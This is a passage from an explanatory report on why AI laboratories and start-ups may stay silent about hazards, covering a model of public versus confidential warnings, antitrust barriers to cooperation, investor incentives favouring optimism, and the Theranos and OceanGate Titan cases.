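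B now pursues only 20% of public warnings, so an advanced laboratory that warns publicly expects to lose 0.4 through pursuit, the same amount it would give up by reporting confidentially. Of the 600 advanced laboratories, 64 warn publicly and 56 report confidentially. Less advanced laboratories have less to fear from pursuit, and 96 of them warn publicly. Public warnings and confidential reports total 216, up from 120, while pursuits fall from 60 to 32. About 4.3 accidents are avoided per 1,000 findings, up from 1.2.

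B's belief stays at 64 ÷ 160 = 0.4. If B concluded that any laboratory still warning in public must be behind, it would stop pursuing, and advanced laboratories would go back to public warnings because these are worth more to them.

Closing the public channel would be a mistake in this example. With confidential reports alone, 200 laboratories would report, but only 2.8 accidents would be avoided because too few defenders would hear the warnings. Keeping both channels also solves the problem with rewards. If both kinds of report earn the same reward, raising that reward brings in more reports without increasing the share of public warnings that B pursues, because that share depends only on the difference in value between the channels.

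### When news of progress deters rivals

These results depend on B gaining more by chasing an advanced laboratory than a less advanced one. If A's lead were too large to close, news of it would discourage B, and advanced laboratories would have an extra reason to speak. Ding contrasts the model with two 2026 papers in which deterrence matters. Kocourek and Kováč work out when revealing a breakthrough discourages a rival from continuing its research. Shao and colleagues study milestones that show both that a task is feasible and that the leader is further ahead. They find that firms disclose when a milestone deters rivals more than it encourages them.

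An earlier paper, *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021), shows how deterrence works. In its model, two firms compete for a patent that requires two breakthroughs. Each firm chooses its level of effort, and each extra unit costs more than the last. As a benchmark, Kocourek lets the firms see each other's progress. If the prize and the cost parameter are set to 1 and interest is ignored, the equations give an effort of 0.36 for each firm at the start. If one firm makes the first breakthrough, the firm left behind cuts its effort to 0.25. If that firm then catches up, the leader raises its effort from 0.38 to 0.67. News of a rival's success therefore discourages a firm that has fallen behind but spurs a leader whose rival has caught up.

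Kocourek then lets firms keep a breakthrough secret or prove it without giving away the technology. Revealing it slows a rival that is still behind, but makes the rival work harder once it has caught up. It also puts the firm that revealed it at a disadvantage, because the rival will never reveal its own success in return. Firms announce breakthroughs at once if they take a long time to achieve, but never if they come easily, since the rival will soon catch up. In between, each firm waits, hoping the other will reveal a breakthrough first.

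In other models, firms have further reasons for secrecy. One firm's breakthrough can show a competitor that the problem is easier than the competitor feared. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes a model by Choi in which one firm's early success always helps the other for this reason. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) find that very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing interim breakthroughs, which slows innovation overall.

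Frontier AI looks more like the races in which rivals respond to news by speeding up than those in which they give up. Chris Meserole, head of the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, testified that the lead of US models over foreign ones had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Competitors can hope to close a gap that small. OpenAI's quick start on the Navier–Stokes problem also fits pursuit better than deterrence. Nobody has yet measured how often safety warnings have either effect, and a small company far behind the leaders might well give up where a large one would speed up.

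### How well the model fits real warnings

In Ding's model nobody can doubt a warning, but in practice laboratories often cannot publish their proof because details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. A rival may then believe that the laboratory has a capable system but not that the system is dangerous. In the worked example, dismissing the hazard would lower B's extra cost h from 2 to 0 and its threshold u from 0.4 to 0.2, so B would pursue 64% of warnings instead of half. Managers who think such warnings are overblown are therefore more likely to respond by speeding up.

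The model also has only one rival. Adding more rivals might not multiply the amount of pursuit, because laboratories would warn less if they expected several competitors to chase them. The most eager competitor would probably matter most, because that competitor would already be keeping advanced laboratories silent. A greater omission is that B has no hazard findings of its own. Real competitors test similar systems and may already know about a danger when someone else announces it. They would then learn less about the hazard from the warning, and more about who else has reached it.

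Finally, Ding's warnings contain no direct report of capability, though real ones often do. Anthropic published summaries of benchmark results alongside its April warning, so competitors did not have to infer its progress from the hazard alone. If every warning in the example revealed whether the laboratory was advanced, B would pursue all the advanced ones and none of the others. At a benefit of 1.4, no advanced laboratory would warn. But a company that is about to publish its benchmark results to attract customers reveals little more by adding a warning. Companies should therefore fear pursuit most when their systems are still secret. Anthropic cited the risk of accelerating other developers when it redacted evidence from a November 2026 assessment by METR, an independent evaluator.

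### Sharing findings with rivals

Ding's confidential channel works because B never sees the report, whereas sharing between laboratories gives the finding directly to B. B can then fix the same fault if its own system has it. But sharing tells B at least as much about A's progress as a public warning would, so an advanced laboratory still has a reason not to share. An intermediary could warn other laboratories of the hazard without naming the source, though with so few frontier developers, they might guess which one it was.

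*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways laboratories could cooperate. They could tell each other about incidents and near misses, test each other's models, pool computing power for safety work, or agree to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic jointly evaluated models in 2025, but only ones they had already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have feared regulators would object to work on unreleased models. Commercial caution is an equally good explanation, because a rival that tests an unreleased model learns how good it is.

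OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum. In April 2026 Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that three of them were using it to detect distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on their models' outputs. All three lose money if others copy their models, so their cooperation against copying is weak evidence that they would tell each other about faults in their own products.

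### The antitrust risk

Even the work on distillation made the companies' lawyers nervous. Meserole testified that the Forum's members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" to discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Just Security presumes that existing law allows laboratories to share some information about security risks. An agreement to delay new models is much riskier, because it resembles a deal to restrict output, which courts may condemn outright. Arguing that the delay makes people safer may not help. One of the antitrust experts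 questioned in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought a Supreme Court decision arguably stops courts from offsetting harm to competition with other kinds of benefits.

In Ding's model, an agreement not to speed up would help safety most. If B could commit to never pursuing, A would lose nothing by warning. In the worked example, 280 laboratories would then warn publicly instead of 120, avoiding 8.4 accidents instead of 1.2.

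Uncertainty about antitrust law discourages companies from sharing even information that is probably legal to share. In December 2024, the federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months. Private parties can also sue. In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down, an alleged agreement made in public, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Whatever the courts decide, the case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage executives from saying publicly that the industry should slow down.

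A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 would protect companies that share information, help each other or coordinate delays to address listed AI security risks. These include help with building biological weapons and a substantial loss of human ability to oversee or disable AI. Companies would have to prove they acted in good faith and only to address those risks, and notify the Department of Justice before a coordinated delay. An article in Just Security supports the bill, though its writers work with an institute that advised the bill's sponsors. The article compares the bill with a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks, which Congress passed after companies remained unsure despite a reassuring statement from the antitrust agencies.

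In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked that rivals be allowed to coordinate on slowing development. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the combination would protect established firms from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

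It is hard to tell how much antitrust law contributes to the silence between laboratories. Most of the evidence comes from the companies and their lawyers, who would benefit from an exemption, and Just Security acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also keep laboratories from sharing information. Clearer law would help laboratories that already want to share, but it would have little effect on an advanced laboratory that stays silent because it does not want competitors to know how far ahead it is.

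Reporting to a government office or an independent body would suit that laboratory better, because it requires no agreement between competitors and need not reveal anything to them. Ding suggests that such a body should also keep confidential records of compulsory safety tests. It could then compare what laboratories found with what they chose to announce.

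## How competition for investment favours optimism

A laboratory that worries about its rivals can keep its results secret, but a company that needs money has to tell investors something. Many young technology companies raise money from venture capital funds. Most of the companies these funds invest in fail, but the funds hope to sell their shares in a few for many times the purchase price. This approach affects which founders the funds back and what founders stand to lose by talking about the dangers of their technology.

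### Why a few large successes matter so much

*VC Fund Returns Are More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2020) cites data from the investment firm Correlation Ventures showing that investors lost money in 65% of financing rounds and got back more than ten times their investment in only 4%. An unsigned memo, *The Tail That Wags the Dog*, adds that about 0.5% of the 21,000 financings in the firm's data earned at least 50 times the investment, and that these produced most of the industry's returns. AVC's *The Hit Rate* (2019), written by a venture investor, calls the share of money that earns at least tenfold the key to venture returns.

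An investor who backs a bad company can lose no more than the stake, but one who turns down a company that would have returned 50 times the stake misses a profit of 49 times the stake. Funds therefore have good reason to fear missing a winner more than backing a loser.

Suppose a fund can back one of two projects. Project X has a 60% chance of returning 3 times the stake, for an average return of 1.8 times the stake. Project Y has a 5% chance of returning 50 times the stake, for an average of 2.5. Y also has a 5% chance of doing outsiders harm worth 40 times the stake, an average harm of 2. The fund prefers Y because its average return is higher. After subtracting the harm, Y is worth only 0.5 to society, while X is still worth 1.8. Y's value to society is less than the stake, so society would be better off if nobody funded it. The fund would switch to X only if it bore more than 35% of the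 harm.

Someone who can afford only one investment might still choose X, since Y fails 19 times in 20. But a fund that backs 40 separate projects like Y makes a profit if at least one succeeds, which happens 87% of the time. Spreading the money makes the fund safer but doesn't protect the public, and there is also an 87% chance that at least one of the 40 projects harms outsiders, by as much as the whole fund invested.

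Making the company pay for the harm would not always change the fund's choice. If the harm is unrelated to whether Y succeeds, the company will usually have failed and be unable to pay, so the fund's average return drops only from 2.5 to 2.4. Liability does change the choice if the harm comes with success, for example because only a widely used product can do so much damage. The company would then be worth 50 and owe 40, Y's average return would fall to 0.5, and the fund would choose X.

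Y's founder has a reason to hide the harm even if the fund does not care about it for its own sake. If news of the danger led regulators to delay the product, and the delay cut its chance of success from 5% to 3.5%, Y would return 1.75 on average and the fund would invest in X instead.

The odds assumed for Y are also generous. At the 0.5% rate in the Correlation data, Y would return a quarter of the stake on average. To raise money, its founder has to convince the fund that Y is about ten times as likely as an ordinary start-up to become a huge success.

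### What investors ask and how founders answer

Kanze, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *We Ask Men to Win and Women Not to Lose*, studied how investors question founders, to explain why women raise less venture money than men. They did not study how investors react to hazards. They transcribed the 1,857 questions that 140 investors asked the founders of 189 companies at TechCrunch Disrupt between 2010 and 2016. At this start-up competition in New York, founders present for six minutes, then take investors' questions for another six.

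Coders who did not know the speakers' sex sorted investors' questions by whether they were about gains, such as how the company would win customers or how large its market was, or about avoiding losses, such as whether it could keep its customers or was breaking even. According to the Academy of Management's *Investor Biases Widen the Startup Funding Gender Gap* (2018), 67% of the questions to men were about gains. Both male and female investors mostly asked women about losses.

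Companies that were asked mostly about gains raised $16.8 million on average, and those asked mostly about losses raised $2.3 million. Most founders talked about whichever they were asked about. Among those asked mostly about losses, founders who replied by talking about gains raised $7.9 million on average, and those who talked about losses raised $563,270.

These field results are correlations. The funding figures cover each company's whole life, so some of the money may have arrived before the competition, and investors may be more likely to ask thriving companies about growth. However, Kanze and colleagues found no significant link between an outside quality score and the type of question. The comparison between $7.9 million and $563,270 is based on only about 30 companies, so a few very successful ones could account for much of the gap.

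The researchers therefore also ran an experiment. They played recordings of question-and-answer sessions with four invented companies to 194 angel investors (wealthy people who invest their own money) and 106 members of the public. The recordings gave no figures on revenue or market size, so listeners could judge the companies only by what was said. Each listener divided an imaginary $400,000 among the four companies.

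The angel investors gave an average of $133,259 to a company whose founder was asked about gains and $66,741 to one whose founder was asked about losses. A founder who answered questions about losses by talking about gains received $81,113, against $52,369 for one who answered them directly. Members of the public showed the same pattern. No real money was at stake, but in this part of the study the way people talked did cause the difference. Talking about gains made up only part of the shortfall, since an equal split would have given each company $100,000.

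Kanze and colleagues advise founders to use this technique, for example by answering a question about how the company will defend its market share with how fast the market is growing. The advice is reasonable for women who face harder questions than men do. But a founder who did the same when asked about safety would leave the question unanswered, and the experiment suggests that investors might give the company more money as a result.

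However, nobody in the study admitted that a product could hurt people. An investor might dislike defensive answers about customers but still respect a founder who names a hazard and explains how to control it. Kanze and colleagues suggest that talk of avoiding losses may do better in fields that aim to reduce harm, such as social enterprise.

### Founders who believe their own forecasts

Many founders sound optimistic because they are optimistic. In a 1988 survey of 2,994 new business owners, Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg found that 81% rated their own chance of success at seven in ten or better, and a third rated it at ten in ten. The owners were less hopeful about other businesses like theirs.

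Competition for money can favour whichever of these founders most overestimates the chance of success, even if nobody lies. Suppose ten founders each have a version of Project Y whose real chance of success is 3%, which makes it worth 1.5 times the stake. Nine judge the odds correctly, but the tenth sincerely believes they are 5%. If investors take founders at their word, only the tenth founder's project looks better than Project X and gets funded. Someone who overestimates the chance of success may well underestimate the chance of harm too, and would then see little reason to warn anyone.

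Experienced investors know this and discount what they hear. But if they halve every founder's estimate, a founder who truthfully reports a 5% chance will seem to have a 2.5% chance, and the project will seem to be worth 1.25, so Project X gets the money. Realistic founders in such a market have to exaggerate to get a fair valuation.

### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to run laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, her partner at the time, became its president in 2009, after guaranteeing a loan that kept it going. According to *USA v. Holmes* (2025), the Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling in their criminal cases, he told Holmes in November 2013 that the company had about $15 million in cash and was spending up to $2 million a week, a rate at which the cash would last about two months.

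From late 2013 to 2015, Theranos raised more than $700 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of investments, sued over how the company raised the money. The table combines allegations from the SEC's complaint against Balwani (2018) with trial evidence that prosecutors at the U.S. Attorney's Office cite in their *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023).

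| Subject | What investors heard | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Range of tests | The Theranos device could run more than 1,000 tests | It ran at most 12 of the 200 or more tests on the menu |
| Equipment | Theranos made all its own analysers | Other manufacturers' machines ran most of the tests |
| Outside checks | Pfizer and other drug companies had validated the device | Theranos wrote the reports and Holmes added the companies' logos |
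| Military use | Soldiers used it on the battlefield and in medical helicopters | They never did, and three military contracts earned about $300,000 |
| Revenue in 2014 | $120–140 million | Little more than $100,000 |
| Walgreens pharmacies | 800 or 900 stores by the end of 2015 | Walgreens had cut its target for 2015 from 500 stores to 200 |

Theranos gave other audiences different numbers. In October 2014, the same month Balwani gave investors that revenue projection, he told potential insurers that Theranos was losing $8–9 million a month. A firm Theranos had hired to value its shares was using a revenue figure of about $1 million. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, a speaker can become more honest by addressing two audiences together. Theranos spoke to each audience privately, so investors could not compare its figures.

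Theranos was secretive about how its tests worked. A Pfizer representative testified that Theranos's answers to technical questions had been oblique, deflective or evasive. Important visitors gave blood and watched a Theranos device that appeared to be testing it, while staff secretly ran some of the samples on other companies' machines. The SEC alleged that Balwani made laboratory staff use code names for those machines in the computer system to hide their use even from colleagues.

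Holmes testified in her own defence that Theranos treated its changes to other companies' machines as trade secrets. Fear of copying could justify keeping the details of those changes private, but it could not justify telling investors that Theranos bought no such machines, because disclosing the purchases would not have shown anyone how to copy the changes. One investment fund, PFM, sent two pages of questions to make sure it understood what the device could do, and was told that "there were no limitations".

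Staff at Theranos objected without success. The company had promised Walgreens that it would start testing patients in September 2013, and Walgreens had made its next payment depend on the launch. Several scientists resigned beforehand because Theranos was about to test patients with unreliable devices. Holmes replied that she had promised the customer and had little choice. The laboratory's director, Adam Rosendorff, repeatedly took his concerns to Holmes and Balwani and concluded that management cared "more about PR and fundraising than about patient care". He resigned in November 2014. Balwani's dermatologist replaced him, visiting the laboratory twice and working about ten hours in total that year.

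Two junior employees, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, had reported failed quality checks in early 2014. In spring 2015 Holmes and Balwani learned that John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal* was investigating the company. They identified Cheung, Shultz and Rosendorff as his sources, and Holmes tried to silence all three by threatening lawsuits. Carreyrou published in October 2015, and federal inspectors found failings that put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Holmes later conceded in court that the inspectors' report had vindicated Cheung and Shultz.

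In 2018 Holmes and Theranos settled with the SEC, and she gave up majority voting control of the company (SEC, *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud*, 2018). A jury later convicted her of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients, although one patient had wrongly tested positive for HIV and another had been wrongly told that she would miscarry. A separate jury convicted Balwani. Holmes was sentenced to 135 months and Balwani to 155 (CBS News, *Appeals court upholds convictions of Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes*), and the trial court ordered them to repay investors $452 million. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions, sentences and repayment order in February 2025 and issued an amended ruling that December (*Order and Amended Opinion*, 2025). The Supreme Court has since declined to hear Balwani's appeal (Law360, *Justices Won't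 Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*). Holmes has approval to move to a halfway house in August 2027 (Faheid, *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*, 2026).

The internal records meet the test for a charge of dishonesty because they show that Holmes and Balwani knew about the problems while telling investors otherwise. The shortage of cash and the Walgreens payment gave them a financial motive. Many start-ups run short of money without forging reports, so competition for investment cannot fully explain the fraud, but it does explain why Holmes and Balwani stood to gain from the false claims.

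The case is weaker evidence that investors ignore harm to others. Several investors testified that they would have been shocked to learn the truth, which suggests they cared a great deal whether the device worked, but they did not check. Daniel Mosley, an investor whom Holmes defrauded, considered the supposed Pfizer report the most extensive evidence that the technology was reliable. Pfizer had told Holmes years earlier that it had no foreseeable use for the device, and could have told Mosley the same if he had asked.

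### Investors who reward caution

Some investors do well by avoiding failures. In Fortune's *For startups, there's more than just hits and misses* (2010), a venture investor described building a strong 15-year record without any hundredfold successes, partly by keeping failures below a third of all investments. In a model published by the CFA Institute (2026), an association of investment professionals, getting 10% better at avoiding losses raises after-tax returns by roughly 10–12%, while finding 10% more huge winners raises them by only a fraction of that. Investors who think this way have good reason to ask founders what could go wrong and to value an honest answer. But they want to avoid their own losses, so their calculations would not include Project Y's harm to outsiders.

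A reputation for safety can also attract money. In April 2025 Safe Superintelligence, an AI company that had promised not to release a product until it had built a safe superintelligent system, raised $2 billion at a reported valuation of $32 billion. But its co-founder Ilya Sutskever had been OpenAI's chief scientist, and his record may have attracted investors more than the promise did.

Anthropic, a larger example, put government business at risk to keep safeguards on its model. In late February 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after Dario Amodei refused to remove them, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. Its valuation nevertheless rose from $380 billion that month to $965 billion in May, when it raised $65 billion and overtook OpenAI, which was worth $852 billion.

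These events count against the simple claim, made by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that pessimism about AI deters investment. But they do not establish that investors pay extra for safety. Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year by the time of the May round, up from $10 billion a year earlier, and growth like that would have attracted money to almost any company. Its warnings also suggest that its technology is powerful, which investors may like for reasons unrelated to caution.

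Separating these explanations would require comparing companies with similar sales and technology but different reputations for safety, and there are too few frontier developers for that. A decision that clearly reduces a company's sales would be more informative. SAN predicts that if OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot while Anthropic holds back, analysts may call Anthropic slow and too safe, even if Anthropic believes waiting was right.

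## How warnings are recast as pessimism or lack of vision

A founder who has promised investors a huge success will eventually meet someone who thinks the product is dangerous. Answering that critic's evidence takes time and may show that the critic is right. Talking about the critic, or about the harm done by speaking up, is quicker. Companies do this with four common replies.

One way to recast a warning as pessimism is to attribute it to the warner's gloomy temperament. OceanGate took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. In July 2022, one of its contractors complained of constant navigation errors and passed on customers' reports of a loud bang inside the vessel. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), a director told her, "You have a bad attitude, you don't have an explorer mindset," and the company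 sent her home early. OceanGate spent customers' fees on running costs as soon as it received them, so it needed the dives to go ahead.

A company can also suggest that its critics cannot see what the technology will achieve. In 2018 OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, told a critic that his own methods went against "submersible orthodoxy" but that this was "the nature of innovation" (Fortune, 2024). Rush had scheduled his first Titanic expedition for that June.

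People can also dismiss a warning by suggesting that the warner has a hidden interest. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, told an investment conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* points out that Huang has an interest too, because he can sell more chips if AI grows quickly and governments place few restrictions on it.

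Some also reply that the warning itself does harm. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented was "a form of murder". His venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, owns shares in many AI companies.

A warning can be correct even if any of these replies is true of the person who gave it. For example, a pessimistic engineer who owns shares in a competitor can still be right about a crack in a hull.

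### David Lochridge's inspection report

Titan's cabin was a carbon-fibre cylinder glued to titanium ends. Deep-diving submersibles normally have steel or titanium cabins, usually spherical because a sphere spreads the pressure evenly. David Lochridge, an experienced submersible pilot and OceanGate's director of marine operations, had to inspect Titan before his team took it over from the engineers.

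His inspection report (OceanGate, 2018), finished on 18 January, listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention. The most serious entry concerned the hull. A coating prevented him from examining the outside, but pieces cut from the ends of the cylinder had visible voids and separated layers. He feared that repeated pressure would weaken the bonds between the layers, so he asked for non-destructive tests for internal flaws before anyone dived in Titan. He also noted that the engineering director had refused to give him the pressure-test records for the viewport.

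Rush, Lochridge and three colleagues discussed the report for two hours the next day. "No-one is dying under my watch," Rush said, according to BBC News' *Boss of Titan sub firm said*. He acknowledged that OceanGate had hired Lochridge for his attention to detail and safety, but said their ideas of the right approach were "fundamentally opposite". He said he would not force anyone to join his "religion". Four days later OceanGate fired Lochridge, citing an impasse over the hull. Lochridge later testified that he lost his job for being "anti-project", although he had hoped to dive to the Titanic himself (The Pulse of NH's *OceanGate whistleblower says he had ‘no confidence’ in development of Titan sub*). The U.S. Coast Guard found that OceanGate did nothing in response to his report.

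In February Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency. OceanGate sued him in June, accusing him of giving the agency confidential information. In his *Answer to Complaint* (2018), Lochridge admitted he was not an engineer but said Rush had asked for the report. His qualifications mattered little, since a test would have found the same flaws whoever requested it. OSHA had a backlog of cases and never began its investigation. In December Lochridge withdrew his complaint because of the strain of the legal fight.

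### The industry letter and Rush's reply

In a letter dated 27 March 2018, other submersible specialists in the Marine Technology Society (2018) told Rush of the industry's "unanimous concern" that his experimental approach could have consequences "from minor to catastrophic". They also objected to OceanGate's marketing, which claimed that Titan would meet or exceed the safety standards of DNV, an independent body that checks vessels against published rules. OceanGate had no plans to let DNV assess Titan (NZ Herald's *Titanic submarine*).

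Accounts differ on what happened to the letter. The leadership of the Marine Technology Society maintains that its submarine committee never signed or sent it. The U.S. Coast Guard found that more than 20 professionals signed it and that a draft reached Rush, who phoned the committee's chairman, Will Kohnen, to complain. Kohnen remembered "a frank conversation" in which they "agreed to disagree", according to Marine Technology News. His main objection was that OceanGate had skipped certification, rather than any single design flaw.

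That same month Rob McCallum, a deep-sea exploration specialist who had helped develop OceanGate's Titanic expeditions, urged Rush to stop using Titan until an independent agency had certified it. Rush replied that he was tired of people in the industry who raised "a safety argument" to block innovation and keep new companies out of their small market, and that he had far too often heard the "baseless cries" that he would kill someone. McCallum told Morelle, Francis and Evans of BBC News that the exchange ended when OceanGate's lawyers threatened legal action.

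Rush accused his critics of timid thinking, self-interest and holding back progress. In the passages Fortune quotes, his only comment on their evidence is the word "baseless."

Rush had some grounds for suspicion, because companies that have already paid for certification gain if a newcomer has to pay for it too, and the letter openly mentioned that an accident would hurt everyone in the industry. But fear of an accident also gave the signatories a reason to look hard for real dangers. They were asking for a check by an organisation that did not compete with Rush, which would have been the best way to prove them wrong if the hull was sound.

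### How the hull failed

In June 2018 OceanGate lowered Titan to 4,000 metres with nobody inside, and in December Rush took it almost as deep alone. The company announced that his dive had completely validated its engineering. But one deep dive cannot show how a hull will hold up after many, which was Lochridge's concern.

In April 2019 the owner of another submarine joined a deep dive and heard cracking sounds like gunshots. He warned Rush that part of the hull seemed to be breaking down, and Rush answered that he planned up to five more dives to collect data. The next month a pilot found a crack about four feet long in the carbon fibre. OceanGate told customers that it had cancelled that summer's expedition because its support ship had withdrawn, and did not mention the crack.

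OceanGate then built a second carbon-fibre hull, the one in which customers heard the bang in July 2022. Strain readings from the hull shifted after that dive, but OceanGate kept using it. On 18 June 2023 Titan imploded on its way to the Titanic, killing Rush and the four other people on board.

In August 2025 the U.S. Coast Guard called the disaster preventable. Its investigators mainly blamed poor engineering. OceanGate had never worked out how many dives the hull could survive, and it relied on a monitoring system without properly analysing the data. The investigators also listed the company's treatment of its staff among the primary causes, because firings and the threat of more had discouraged people from raising safety concerns.

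The following year the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* concluded that the cylinder had probably failed from damage that built up with each dive. Lochridge had inspected the earlier hull, so he could not have seen the flaws in this one, but he had described this kind of failure more than five years before it happened.

A shortage of money explains more of Rush's behaviour than fear of rivals does. He advanced OceanGate $1.85 million between June 2022 and May 2023, and the company asked employees to go without pay for a time. The investigators blamed his overconfidence as well as the financial pressure. He piloted Titan himself, so he evidently believed it was safe. Elizabeth Holmes, by contrast, knew that what she told Theranos's investors was false. Rush may have misled himself more than anyone else with his replies to his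 critics. Once he decided that they were protecting their market, he had little reason to treat their objections as information about his hull.

### From Andreessen's manifesto to campaign advertising

Many warnings about AI concern systems that nobody has built yet, so they are harder to check than warnings about a hull. This makes labels more tempting, and people on both sides use them.

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay from June 2023, Andreessen argued that AI is code built by people, without the drives that evolution gives animals, and so has no reason to want to kill anyone. A critic can answer that a system might cause harm while pursuing a goal that people gave it. But the essay also divided those who call for regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who expect to profit from the rules. By October, when he published *The Techno-Optimist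 Manifesto*, labels had largely replaced the argument. The manifesto lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the names of what it calls a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology.

Leading the Future, a US political committee, used similar replies in election campaigns. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its leaders, Josh Vlasto, told the *Wall Street Journal* that "a vast force" was trying to slow AI down and keep American workers from benefiting.

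The committee's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. He had sponsored a state bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The committee argued that such laws would slow American progress and help China win the AI race. It is reasonable to debate a law's drawbacks, but this argument does not address whether the dangers are real. Later advertisements, which had even less to do with AI safety, attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplied the US immigration authorities.

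### Jensen Huang's replies

Huang has dismissed warnings about AI throughout 2026. On a podcast in January, he complained that "very well-respected people" had done damage with a "doomer narrative". He said so much pessimism was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. Anthropic has raised money while issuing warnings, which counts against this claim. Huang also called company leaders who ask for more regulation "deeply conflicted". TechSpot thought he meant Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had argued for tighter limits on exporting advanced chips to China. Such limits would cost Nvidia sales. In the same interview, however, Huang admitted that it would be "too simplistic" to dismiss either side entirely.

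By July, Huang sounded more certain. In Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, he called it "complete nonsense" that AI would end humanity or destroy half of American jobs. He urged policymakers not to restrict AI because of scenarios that had not happened, and to listen to more than "one or two" chief executives. He also said some companies hoped for regulations that would benefit them. David Sacks had already accused Anthropic of this while serving as the White House's AI adviser, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had called Anthropic's April warning "fear-based marketing".

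Huang made his September remark about cybersecurity the same week that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could soon destroy humanity. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was promoting his own business but was also "genuinely a techno-optimist". Gordon thought Huang would be more credible if he explained specifically why people should be less afraid.

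Huang had already done so on jobs. *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (Ma, 2026) describes an interview that spring in which Huang accused chief executives who predict disaster of thinking they know everything. But he also argued that AI had created more than half a million jobs, and that cheaper programming would increase demand for software because so many problems remain to be solved. He distinguished an engineer's task, writing code, from the job's purpose, solving problems. Data from the hiring site Indeed supported him, showing growing demand for software engineers. Other evidence may outweigh his, but an economist could check these claims without knowing anything about the people he was criticising.

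### What people who disagree about AI risk disagree about

Dismissing people who warn about AI as simply gloomy or unimaginative implies that their arguments are not worth examining. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. They used several language models to break each argument into premises and sort these into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, values and definitions. They then compared optimists' arguments with pessimists' to find the premises on which the two groups conflicted.

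They found about 7,500 pairs of arguments with incompatible conclusions about whether AI threatens human survival. The table shows how often each kind of premise appeared in these arguments and how often it was a root of the disagreement, meaning a conflict that did not depend on another conflict.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
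| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The disagreement between the AI researchers Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, is typical. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a serious failure. In disputes about jobs, almost half of the root disagreements were about forecasts.

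Koçak and colleagues did not study why anyone holds these views, so a gloomy person may still be drawn to gloomy forecasts. Guests on one podcast are also an unusual group, and people do not always give their real reasons in an interview. But in an earlier project, experts with opposing views worked together for months, and they also differed mainly over causes and forecasts. They hardly moved closer together, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to settle the matter by debate. Still, a useful reply has to address those differences, so a company that thinks a warning is wrong should explain which step in the predicted chain of events would not happen.

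### Why attacks on motives work

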